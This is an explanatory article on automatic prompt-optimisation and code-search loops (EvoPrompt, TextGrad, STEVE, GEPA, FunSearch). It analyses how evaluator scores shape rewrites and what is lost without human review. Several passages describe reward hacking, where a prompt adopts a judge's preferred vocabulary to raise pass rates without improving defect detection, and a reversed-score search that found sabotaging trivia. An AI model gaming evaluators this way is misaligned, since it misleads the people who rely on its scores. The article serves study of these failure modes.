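# Self-improving prompt loops: how evaluator scores rewrite a model's instructions, and what happens without human review

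## The parts of a self-improving prompt loop

A self-improving prompt loop is an automatic procedure that rewrites a language model's instructions based on how well the model performs with them. A language model produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. The prompt largely determines what the model does, so the same model can translate a contract or sort mail. *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that subtle differences in a prompt can significantly change a model's performance, and that people who write prompts by hand can only find better ones by trial and error. A loop automates this trial and error without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

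In each turn of the loop, the *generator* works through a set of tasks under the current instruction. This is the model whose instructions the loop is meant to improve, and papers also call it the solver, executor or task model. The *evaluator* scores each result. It may be a test suite, a formula, a list of correct answers or another language model, which is then called a *judge*. The *proposer* reads the current instruction and some of its failures, then writes a new version. It is a separate model call that often uses the same model as the generator. An *acceptance rule* decides whether the new version replaces the current one, called the *incumbent*. The next turn starts from whichever version is kept.

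The proposer's instructions are ordinary prose. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) prints a sample, which describes the model's role as improving a prompt from feedback on examples. It then provides the current prompt, the task, a series of inputs and outputs with their evaluations, and written feedback on each, and includes an instruction to write a single new prompt. It also contains the evaluator's instructions, so the proposer can see the marking criteria as it writes.

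A loop usually works on separate groups of items. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with 100, 200 or 300 examples split into equal halves. One half supplies the failures that the proposer reads. The loop scores the candidates on the other half and picks the best. This second half is the *selection set*, known in most optimisers as the validation set. After three rounds, the researchers score the chosen prompt on a test set of *held-out* items, which are items that played no part in the search.

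### An example with 20 messages

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer messages into billing, delivery, faults and returns. The starting instruction, or seed, is one sentence naming the four categories. The selection set is 20 messages with correct labels, and the generator gets 12 of them right. The proposer reads four failures from a separate batch. Three come from customers who describe a broken product but want their money back, so it adds a sentence telling the generator to file a message under returns whenever the customer asks for a refund, even if the message also reports a fault. Under the new instruction, the generator gets 14 of the 20 right. A *greedy* acceptance rule accepts any rewrite that scores higher, so this one becomes the incumbent and the log records a rise from 60 to 70 per cent.

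The rewrite could have gained two right answers in several ways, such as by repairing two messages and breaking none, or by repairing three and breaking one. The broken one might be from a customer who mentions an old refund while asking where a parcel is. In the second case, sixteen messages came out the same under both instructions. These don't help decide which instruction is better, because only items whose result changes contribute to the measured gain, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the two instructions were equally good in general, each of the four messages that changed would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as favourable to the rewrite as three to one would occur in 5 cases out of 16, or 31 per cent. Even two repaired and none broken would occur one time in four.

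Hu and Tang write the variance of a measured gain as *v*/*n*, where *n* is the number of items and *v* is the share of items that change minus the square of the true gain. If we use the measured gain of 0.10 in place of the true one, *v* is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the standard error is the square root of 0.19/20, or 9.7 percentage points, about as large as the gain itself. This *v* is near the top of the range in Hu and Tang's own runs, which was roughly 0.03 to 0.2. To bring the standard error down to 2 points at this *v*, the shop would need 475 labelled messages.

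The two extra items are weak evidence that the rewrite is better than the seed, because a better instruction is more likely than a worse one to sort more of these 20 messages correctly. They do not establish that the rewrite will sort 70 per cent of next month's messages correctly, or even that it will do better than the seed. A greedy loop does not account for this uncertainty. It writes its next candidates from the new incumbent and, in most systems, scores them on the same 20 messages again.

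### Chance and exploitation

Suppose the shop now labels 400 more messages that the loop has never used, and the seed gets 61 per cent of them right and the rewrite 63 per cent. The rewrite's *inflation* is its score on the selection set minus its score on these held-out messages, which is 7 points. The *overstatement* of the gain is the 10-point improvement the loop reported minus the 2-point improvement on the held-out messages, which is 8 points.

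A score is inflated by chance when the loop keeps a version that happened to do well on the particular items in its selection set. This can happen even if the evaluator marked every answer correctly, and the score drops when the version is tested on new items.

*Reward hacking* means raising the evaluator's score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. It depends on a flaw in the evaluator, such as a judge that gives higher scores to certain phrases. Fresh items scored by the same evaluator will therefore show the same false gain.

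The main reason to distinguish the two is that they need different checks. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a production system in which one prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. More test cases under the same judge would have confirmed the 80 per cent, so exposing the problem took a measure independent of the judge.

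### Where systems differ

Loops differ first in the *artifact*, the text that they edit and keep. *Goldsmith* (2026), a system for annotating text, edits only the working definition that the annotating model applies. Agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, have more parts that a loop can edit. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs that can edit progressively more of the agent. ReasoningBank distils finished tasks into short memory items and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the program code that controls the agent.

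Feedback may be just a number. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which ranks instructions either by the share of answers the generator gets right or by the probability it assigns to the right answer. Other loops add written criticism, which can show the proposer what went wrong as well as how often. In *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), an evaluator marks each response correct or incorrect against known answers, a second model call turns the marks into plain-language criticism, and a third revises the prompt, for up to ten rounds. Such criticism can still be aimed only at raising the score. *STEVE* (2026) prints the text that requests it, which includes the sentence "Our only goal is to improve the above metric, and nothing else."

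Whether a program or a judge does the scoring matters more for reward hacking. A program can run code against tests, execute a database query or check a proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as the clearest signal where the task permits them. For the many tasks that don't, a judge can score helpfulness or the quality of an argument against written criteria, but it may reward superficial compliance, a risk the paper discusses for judges used in training. Programs have gaps too, because a test suite covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

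The last choice is who or what accepts a change. Greedy acceptance is the simplest rule. *HERO* (2026) compares four candidates with the current prompt on the same 50 examples, then runs up to two more batches of 50 where they seem most useful. It accepts the best candidate only if its estimated improvement exceeds one percentage point, which is slightly stricter than greedy acceptance. This threshold would change nothing in the shop's loop, where one message in 20 is already worth 5 points. A loop can also hold each change until a person approves it.

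### A text that persists

Three other techniques also use scores to improve a model's output and are easy to confuse with a prompt loop. One is retraining, which changes the model's weights. Ren and colleagues divide an agent into its model and its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. They describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining. Chen and colleagues note that retraining a large model after every session would be prohibitively expensive, and that training it on a few recent interactions tends to weaken its general abilities.

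*Best-of-n selection* draws *n* answers to one input, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer's mistakes can do harm, because a larger *n* gives more chances to draw an answer that the scorer overrates. But the model's weights and instructions stay the same, so these mistakes don't affect how the model answers the next input.

Revision within a conversation is the process most similar to the loop, since a model also reads criticism and tries again. But it changes only the agent's working state, which the system usually discards when the task ends. Ren and colleagues distinguish this state from the agent's lasting configuration and reserve "self-improvement" for changes to the configuration. In the shop's case, a model that reconsiders one message and moves it from faults to returns has corrected only that answer. Once the refund sentence is in its prompt, the model will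 apply it to every later message, including kinds of message that weren't among the 20.

Because a prompt persists, an error in it is more serious but also easier to find. Wahi notes that a misleading explanation in a single round of refinement may spoil one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers. People can read a prompt and see which words have changed since the previous version. Developers can restore earlier versions of both prompts and model weights, but a change spread over billions of weights is hard to interpret by looking at them. Even with a prompt, reading the changes doesn't reliably show their effect, since one added line can alter behaviour a great deal and a long addition may do almost nothing. Real systems also mix the techniques. A team may optimise a prompt, sample several answers under it, let a judge choose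 among them and later train a model on the chosen answers. That training can carry an exploit from the prompt into the weights.

### What "unsupervised" means

A loop is *unsupervised* when no person reviews a change before the loop keeps it and builds on it. The word has a different meaning in machine learning, where it describes methods that work without labelled answers. The shop's loop relies on human labels throughout, but it is still unsupervised in the sense used here if nobody reads the refund sentence before it takes effect. Review at the end does not make a loop supervised, because each round has already built on the changes before it.

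People nearly always shape the loop at the start. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), the developers stopped trying to perfect a prompt by hand and spent the time on a dataset, a metric and an optimisation strategy. Those decisions determine what counts as an improvement, and any flaw in them affects every later round. Older systems left more of the judging to a person. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, an early-1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules by hand. Human involvement can range from this heavy reliance to no oversight at all, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts systems as self-evolving even when human approval accompanies their updates.

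### From 2022 to 2026

Automatic search over plain-language instructions began in earnest with APE in November 2022. A model read a few worked examples, proposed a batch of instructions and kept the one with the best score. The default method had no further rounds of rewriting, because Zhou and colleagues tested them and found that they helped only marginally. The selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one benchmark. Among later methods, OPRO showed the model earlier instructions with their scores, ProTeGi turned failures into written criticism, and Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt borrowed mutation and selection from evolutionary algorithms. Other methods edited programs. *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to early work by Lehman and colleagues, who used a language model to alter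 code inside an evolutionary search. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later applied it to mathematics and algorithms. In 2025, GEPA used a model's reflections on failed attempts to revise prompts, and in 2026 Meta-Harness extended the edits to the agent's own control code.

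## How prompt optimisers turn scores into new instructions

Prompt optimisers differ most in how much of the evaluator's output they pass to the proposer, from nothing to a detailed record of each failed attempt. With more detail, the proposer relies less on guesswork, but its rewrites can also follow the evaluator's marking more closely.

### Breeding new prompts from old ones

EvoPrompt applies evolutionary algorithms to prompts. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and alter them to make new ones, and drop the weakest. In *Connecting Large Language Models with Evolutionary Algorithms Yields Powerful Prompt Optimizers*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from ten prompts, some written by people and some by a model, and scored each on a selection set. They then ran one of two evolutionary algorithms for ten rounds.

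In the *genetic algorithm*, each round produces ten children. For each child, the program draws two parents from the ten existing prompts, and a prompt's chance of being drawn is its score divided by the sum of all ten scores. This favours good prompts only slightly, since a prompt that scores 70 per cent becomes a parent 17 per cent more often than one that scores 60. A model then performs *crossover*, merging the parents into one prompt, and *mutation*, changing some of the wording. The program scores the children, pools them with the existing prompts and keeps the best ten of the 20. Most of the selection seems to happen in this last step. When Guo and colleagues drew parents at random regardless of score, accuracy on a five-way sentiment task fell only from 49.9 to 48.7 per cent.

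A conference poster by Guo and colleagues shows how two parent prompts are combined into a new one, called the child. One parent tells the model that it is a categoriser whose "mission is to ascertain the sentiment of the provided text", either favourable or unfavourable. The other tells it to pick a label from a list containing "negative" and "positive", and to return only the label. Crossover keeps the mission from the first and the list of labels from the second. Mutation then shortens the result to "Determine the sentiment of the given sentence and assign a label from ['negative', 'positive']". The child no longer requires the model to return only the label. This could matter a good deal if a program has to read the answers, but the proposer gets no sign of the loss unless the child scores badly.

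*Differential evolution* was developed for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. It forms a new list **y** = **a** + *F*(**b** − **c**), where **a**, **b** and **c** are existing solutions and *F* is a scaling factor. It then mixes components of **y** with those of another solution, **x**, and replaces **x** if the mixture scores better. Guo and colleagues write each operation as an instruction to a language model. The model lists the parts where two random prompts differ (the equivalent of **b** − **c**) and alters them. It then works the altered parts into the best prompt found so far (**a**) and combines the result with another prompt (**x**), which the new prompt replaces if it scores better.

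On the poster, one random prompt has "Categorize" and "tweet" where the other has "Carry out sentiment analysis" and "sentence". The model changes only these parts, because wording shared by surviving prompts has probably helped them survive. On a test of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 75.6 per cent with this restriction and 69.9 per cent when the model could change everything.

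Neither algorithm's request to the proposer contains a score, a failed item or a correct answer. The differential-evolution request includes the best prompt so far, but labels it only "Prompt 3". Because the proposer receives so little information, the method depends on trying many prompts. For ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 selection items, Guo and colleagues' formula gives 20,100 model calls, only 100 of which are used to write a prompt.

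The reported scores are dated, as they come from Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. Its average score over seven classification tasks was 71.07 per cent with human-written instructions, 73.80 with APE, 76.25 with the genetic algorithm and 77.05 with differential evolution. Some of the winning prompts are odd. For sorting questions into six types, the best prompt asked for answers "understandable for non-native English speakers". The model still classified 68.0 per cent of the test questions correctly with that prompt, against 50.6 with the human-written instruction. Selecting prompts by score doesn't remove irrelevant phrases that do no measurable harm.

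Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues introduced in 2023, also evolves the instructions that produce the mutations. Each member of its population pairs a task prompt with a *mutation prompt* that tells the proposer how to vary it. For the shop in the earlier example, a mutation prompt might read "Rewrite this so that a new employee could follow it". The program compares two members and overwrites the weaker with a mutated copy of the stronger. It occasionally has the model rewrite the mutation prompt too. Mutation prompts aren't scored directly, so they survive only if the task prompts they help to write do well. Most of the requests Promptbreeder sends to the proposer, like EvoPrompt's, contain prompts without scores.

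OPRO, by Yang and colleagues in the same year, does put scores in the request. The proposer receives a list of earlier instructions with their scores, from lowest to highest, and a few sample problems. Its task is to write an instruction that will score higher still. The shop's list would show the one-sentence seed with a score of 60, then the refund version with 70. The proposer might infer that the refund sentence helped, but it could not tell which messages the sentence had fixed or broken, because the list gives only total scores.

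### Written criticism as a gradient

In ordinary machine learning, a *gradient* is a set of numbers that measure how a small change in each of a model's weights would change its error. Training adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody can compute a gradient for a prompt when the model is available only through a company's interface, so ProTeGi and TextGrad use written advice instead.

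ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues published in 2023 and which some papers call APO, shows a model items with known answers that the generator got wrong. The model diagnoses the cause of the errors, and the method edits the prompt to address the diagnosis. ProTeGi keeps several candidate prompts at once and uses a *bandit* procedure, which spends more evaluations on those that look promising. In 2023 Guo and colleagues ran it on four two-way classification tasks. It reached 70.6 per cent on the subjectivity task, where human-written prompts did little better than guessing, and stayed within about a point of the standard human-written instruction on the other three.

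TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the analogy to the *chain rule*, the calculus rule for working out how an early quantity affects a final one through the steps between them. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* describes the corresponding model calls. The first reads an evaluation of the generator's answer and describes how that answer should change; the evaluation may include the correct answer. The second uses this description to work out how the prompt should change, and the last rewrites the prompt. For the shop, the advice might begin as "this message belongs under returns", become "the prompt should cover refund requests", and end as the new refund sentence. The call that rewrites the prompt therefore receives the correct answers only indirectly, through the advice. The analogy is incomplete even in theory, because nothing in it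 corresponds to the step size, which sets how far each weight moves.

### Training on wrong answers

If written criticism worked like a gradient, training items with wrong answers should make the prompt worse. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor* tests this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run rewrote the prompt ten times, using three training items each time. In the "naive" runs, every rewrite replaced the previous prompt without a check. In the "validated" runs, the loop wrote three candidates at a time, scored them on 50 further items and replaced the prompt only if the best candidate scored higher.

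Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. The six validated comparisons are weak evidence, because with five runs per configuration they had only a 12 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect. The six naive comparisons had a 79 per cent chance of detecting one, with 30 runs per configuration, so they are fair evidence against a large effect but could have missed a small one. Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy only in the naive runs on the logic puzzles. Those were also the only runs in which TextGrad's chain of separate calls significantly outperformed a single call that read the evaluation and rewrote the prompt.

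In a longer experiment, the optimiser made 100 rewrites from the same 30 training items. The prompts scored about as well on those items after 100 rewrites as after the first ten, whereas a network trained by real gradients would typically have memorised them. When the labels were consistently wrong, the prompts did not pick up the wrong answers.

The paper's explanation is that the rewrites mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep answers short enough or avoid concluding "unknown", and seldom include a lesson from any one question. This fits another of its results, that asking a model to improve the prompt without any data raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Feedback from training items still raised accuracy more on the arithmetic and, in the naive runs, on the puzzles, so the items evidently contribute something, even if it matters little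 whether their labels are right.

One of the best puzzle prompts raised accuracy by giving the generator a false instruction, that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". Some of them can't be settled. The instruction came from a critic model's incorrect feedback that one such puzzle had a definite solution. It helped because the generator answered "unknown" too often and was usually wrong when it did. The gain wasn't due to luck or a marking error, and new puzzles from the same source would confirm it. It would disappear in a collection where many puzzles have no answer.

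The paper also examined why checking rewrites on a selection set sometimes helps, using 40 new naive runs on the puzzles and 15 validated runs for each number of candidates from one to five. With one candidate per step, the check could only block bad rewrites, and the results were no better than with no check (*p* = 0.44). With five candidates, they were clearly better (*p* = 0.0014). Most of the benefit in this setting came from having several attempts to choose from. But choosing the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the chosen score by chance, so it is hard to get the benefit without the inflation.

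These results come from one model and varied a lot between runs. Yang and colleagues, working with earlier models, saw prompts improve over many steps. The paper suggests that newer models write most of an elaborate prompt on the first attempt, leaving less to add in later rounds.

### Controlling which errors count

*STEVE* keeps TextGrad's model calls but changes which items it draws criticism from and which rewrites it keeps. It starts from an example in which a prompt had 74.1 per cent accuracy. One rewrite based on a failed item raised accuracy to 88.9 per cent, while one based on a correctly answered item cut it to 38.5 per cent. But after 12 rounds of working only from failures, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and accuracy had dropped back to 73.2 per cent.

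In each round, *STEVE* draws four items that the current prompt gets wrong. A model reads them with their correct answers and writes one criticism covering the batch, and the proposer turns this into three candidate prompts. Each candidate then runs on the four hard items and on 20 items drawn from those that the original prompt answered correctly. Its objective is

improvement on the hard items − λ × loss on the preserved items,

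where λ starts at 1.5 and grows by 0.1 each round. The candidate with the highest objective becomes the incumbent if that value is above zero. At the end, a separate validation set decides which of the prompts along the way to return.

The rule is lenient enough to accept changes that lower overall accuracy. In the opening round, a candidate that repairs one hard item in four and breaks three preserved items in 20 has an objective of 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.025, so the loop accepts it. If the original prompt was right 75 per cent of the time and these proportions held generally, accuracy would rise by about 6 percentage points from repaired items and fall by about 11 from broken ones. By the twelfth round λ is 2.6, and repairing one hard item in four no longer makes up for breaking two preserved items in 20. Choosing the final prompt on separate data can still correct for a bad change accepted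 early on.

*STEVE* raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.3 to 86.2 per cent, with GPT-4o writing the criticism and the prompts for a GPT-3.5 generator. Accuracy reached 84.1 per cent without the preservation check, and 82.5 when the method used correct and incorrect items together. Criticising only correct items left it almost unchanged, at 76.5. The preservation check has a stronger claim to be new than error-only criticism, which *STEVE* presents as absent from earlier methods. According to Guo and colleagues, ProTeGi was already working from incorrectly predicted cases in 2023.

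A later comparison used GPT-5.4 mini as the generator and GPT-5.4 to rewrite its prompts. On a hard object-counting task, accuracy was 18 per cent with the starting prompt, 20 with ProTeGi, 44 with TextGrad and 52 with *STEVE*. On a shape-recognition task, the figures were 24, 32, 34 and 44 respectively. These scores are all even numbers, which is consistent with 50 test items per task. If so, *STEVE*'s 8-point lead over TextGrad on object counting is four items. The differences nearly vanished on the larger tests. On 1,009 mathematics problems, *STEVE* beat TextGrad by 0.1 points, or about one problem.

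*STEVE*'s results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that wrong answers do no harm, because the two experiments altered different things. A wrong label still makes the critic treat the attempt as a failure and offer advice, which can be useful if it is general enough. When the critic faults a correct answer, there is no error to fix, so the rewrite may change something that was working. The generators also differed, and a bad instruction may have harmed GPT-3.5 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

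### GEPA

*GEPA*, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), combines written criticism with an evolving pool of prompts. It can optimise a system of several model calls, or *modules*, each with its own prompt. For example, a question-answering system might have one module that writes a search query and another that summarises the results.

1. Score the starting system on every item in the selection set and place it in the pool.
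2. Draw a candidate from the pool and choose one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a *minibatch* of three random training items. Record the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any written feedback from the evaluator.
4. Give the proposer this record with the module's current prompt, and ask for a new prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three items. Discard it unless its average score is higher than before.
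6. Add a version that passes to the pool, and score it on the whole selection set.
7. Return to step 2 until the budget of *rollouts* is spent, a rollout being one scored run on one item. Then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

GEPA's proposer receives more from the evaluator than any earlier proposer. For code, the feedback can include the compiler's error messages. For questions that require several documents, the feedback lists the relevant documents the system hasn't yet found. For a task that involves protecting private data, it splits the score into answer quality and leakage. All of this feedback comes from training items. The proposer never receives the contents of selection items, which affect the search only through their scores.

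The request also asks the proposer to record "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the generator may not have it later. One starting prompt was a single line asking for a search query based on a question and a summary. GEPA expanded it to several sections. The new prompt tells the generator to look for documents that the first search missed. In its example, the summary covers a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should be about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This advice is much more specific than the general tips that *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor* found, although that paper's experiments did not include GEPA.

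The check in step 5 takes little compute, but it is weak. The rewrite is based on feedback on those same three items, so it can pass by fitting them too closely. It can also pass by luck. If one item in five changes its result, as in the shop's example, and each change is equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, a rewrite that is no better than its parent still passes 22 per cent of the time. However, passing only admits the rewrite to the pool. GEPA has no single incumbent, so a poor candidate doesn't displace a better one.

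The Pareto rule in step 2 determines which candidate to develop next. Suppose three of the shop's instructions have these results on five selection messages.

| Instruction | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| B | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |

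For each message, GEPA records which instructions did best. It then removes any instruction that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every message and better on at least one. B dominates A, so GEPA removes A. C has the lowest average but stays because it alone handles message 5. GEPA then picks the next parent at random, weighting each remaining instruction by the number of messages on which it is among the best. B has four such messages and C has two, so C has a one-in-three chance of being picked. If the search ended here, GEPA would return B.

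A greedy search would rewrite B every time and might never find how C solved message 5. Agrawal and colleagues compared the rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score was 48.84 with the starting prompts, 54.89 when each rewrite started from the best candidate, 53.95 when the search kept the best four, and 61.28 with the Pareto rule. One weakness of the Pareto rule is that a lucky answer can keep a candidate under consideration, because the algorithm runs each candidate only once on each selection item and the generators sampled their answers with some randomness.

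IFBench, one of the four tasks, shows why the choice of prompt to return needs held-out data. It measures whether a model obeys constraints such as mentioning a word at least three times. The starting prompts scored 36.90 on its test set, while the greedy search returned prompts that scored 30.44. A search with an optional *merge* step, which combines modules from two lines of descent, returned prompts that scored 28.23. Both searches return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set, and the starting system is one of the candidates, so the returned prompts must have scored at least as well there as the starting ones. The test set deliberately uses kinds of constraint that don't appear in the selection set, so the lower test scores may reflect this difference as well as chance.

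### MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning

MIPROv2, the main prompt optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, writes its candidate texts before the search begins. In the setting they used, it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each module, collecting the examples by running the system and keeping successful attempts. One module has 18 × 18 = 324 combinations and two have 104,976, far too many to test individually. MIPROv2 therefore searches them with *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of which choices tend to score well, uses it to pick the next combination to try, and updates it with the result.

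The evaluator thus affects MIPROv2's texts only by deciding which attempts are good enough to serve as examples. The search uses scores to choose among finished texts, not to write new instructions. If none of the 18 instructions mentions refunds, the search cannot add the point, but GEPA can add it as soon as a refund message fails. On the other hand, MIPROv2's proposer cannot adapt its wording to the evaluator's comments from one round to the next.

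Agrawal and colleagues gave the two methods nearly equal budgets. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average over six tasks was 53.03 for the starting prompts, 58.67 for MIPROv2, 59.14 for TextGrad and 65.22 for GEPA. TextGrad used the same score and feedback functions, but its software couldn't pass on feedback about individual modules, which may explain part of the difference. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B averaged 62.03 when GPT-4.1 Mini used them unchanged, so they evidently contain information about the tasks and not just phrases that suit one model. GEPA's developers made these measurements themselves, and several of them also worked on MIPROv2.

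The Qwen3 8B experiments also include a comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
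| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| IFBench (obeying constraints) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GEPA leads GRPO by 6 points on average and by 19 at most, which the abstract rounds up to 20. The average depends heavily on HotpotQA and HoVer. Over the other four tasks, GEPA's mean lead is 0.65 points, and on AIME-2025 it is 6 points behind. HotpotQA and HoVer use almost the same retrieval program, and both give GEPA a list of the documents still to find, while GRPO learns only from a numerical score. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of this feedback than for prompt rewriting in general, which does best where the evaluator can identify what is missing.

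The claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" refers to IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompts after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 24,000, as it did on every task. GEPA's whole run on IFBench took 3,593 rollouts, and its average over the six tasks was 3,936, about a sixth of GRPO's total. Most of GEPA's rollouts went on scoring candidates on the selection set, so with a smaller set it would use fewer rollouts but choose prompts less reliably.

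GEPA optimises for whatever the score rewards. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and used GEPA to search for additions to a prompt that would lower a model's accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting instruction included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With it in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, because most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Someone reading the prompt would see irrelevant trivia and might well not expect it to reduce accuracy so much.

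A last set of preliminary experiments used GEPA to write programs for specialised chips. The same programming tasks served as both training items and selection set, so that the search could fit them as closely as possible. When GPT-4o revised its code up to ten times in response to errors, its programs used an average of 4.25 per cent of an AMD chip's vector-processing capacity. With GEPA's search, the average rose to 30.52 per cent. Fitting the selection set is harmless here if the evaluator checks the code properly, because the user needs programs only for those tasks.

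## How code-search systems build prompts from their best programs

Code-search loops edit a computer program instead of an instruction. The best-known examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. The language model is only the proposer. There is no generator in the sense used so far, because the finished program runs without a language model. (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, calls the model that writes the programs the "generator".) The evaluator runs and scores each program. The scores mostly determine which earlier programs appear as examples in the proposer's next prompt, while the rest of the prompt changes little.

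### The cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch on several open problems, chiefly the cap set problem. The card game Set illustrates a small version of it. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features (shape, colour, shading and number), each with three possible values. Three cards match if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. The most cards anyone can lay out with no matching three is 20. The cap set problem is to find this maximum for cards with *n* features.

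Mathematicians write each card as a vector, a list of *n* numbers that are each 0, 1 or 2. Three such numbers are all the same or all different exactly when their sum is a multiple of 3. A *cap set* is therefore a collection of vectors in which no three have sums that are multiples of 3 in every position. The largest size is known only for *n* up to six. For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and *X-evolve* (2025), a later code-search system, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10<sup>779</sup>.

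### One turn of FunSearch

A person first writes the evaluator and a *skeleton*, the fixed part of the program. For cap sets, the skeleton gives every vector a priority and adds the highest-priority vector to the set. It then rules out every vector that would complete a forbidden triple, and repeats these steps until no vectors remain. FunSearch changes only the priority function, a few lines of code that take a vector and return a number.

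The starting function returns zero for every vector, so the skeleton takes them in numerical order. With two features, it adds (0,0) and then (0,1), which rules out (0,2). Adding (1,0) rules out (2,0) and (2,2), and adding (1,1) rules out the last two, (1,2) and (2,1). The four chosen vectors form a cap set of the largest possible size. With eight features, the same function keeps exactly the vectors containing only 0s and 1s, which gives a set of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256. To build a larger set, FunSearch has to find a function that orders the vectors better.

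1. Pick an *island*, one of several separate populations in the program database, and draw two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Put both functions in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first. Name them "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", and add the heading of an empty function called "priority_v2" for the model to complete.
3. Run the skeleton with the new function. Discard the function if it crashes, takes too long or produces invalid output. Otherwise, record the size of its cap set as its score.
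4. Store the function and its score in the same island.

The version numbers in the prompt show which function did better, but the prompt contains no scores or criticism. The model presumably continues the pattern by writing a better version. Two examples worked better than one, and each additional example helped less. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a code-writing model from 2023, and preferred a fast model to a stronger one because their searches needed around a million samples.

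To keep the examples varied, FunSearch groups the functions in an island by their pattern of scores across all test inputs. It chooses a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is the temperature. A group that scores *T* points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply an example. The temperature falls as the island fills up, which favors high-scoring groups more strongly, and periodically returns to its starting value. Grouping keeps a hundred near-copies of one function from crowding out a rarer idea. GEPA's Pareto rule has a similar purpose.

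The islands provide variety on a larger scale because they start with the same function but develop separately. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. This lets it abandon a line of functions that has stopped improving without making every island build on the highest-scoring function.

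FunSearch's use of scores is closest to that of EvoPrompt, which also picks parents by score and leaves the scores out of its requests. The main difference is that EvoPrompt produces a prompt, which has no effect until a model reads it, and the model may respond differently to another input or on another run. FunSearch produces a priority function that builds the same cap set every time, and the set can be checked without running the function, the model or FunSearch.

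### What FunSearch found

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. For each of the set's 130,816 pairs of vectors, exactly one other vector would complete a forbidden triple. A short program can confirm that none of those third vectors is in the set.

Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found a set of 512 vectors, so the method is unreliable on this problem. The failed runs don't make the result less certain, because each score is an exact count of vectors, unlike a prompt's score on a small selection set.

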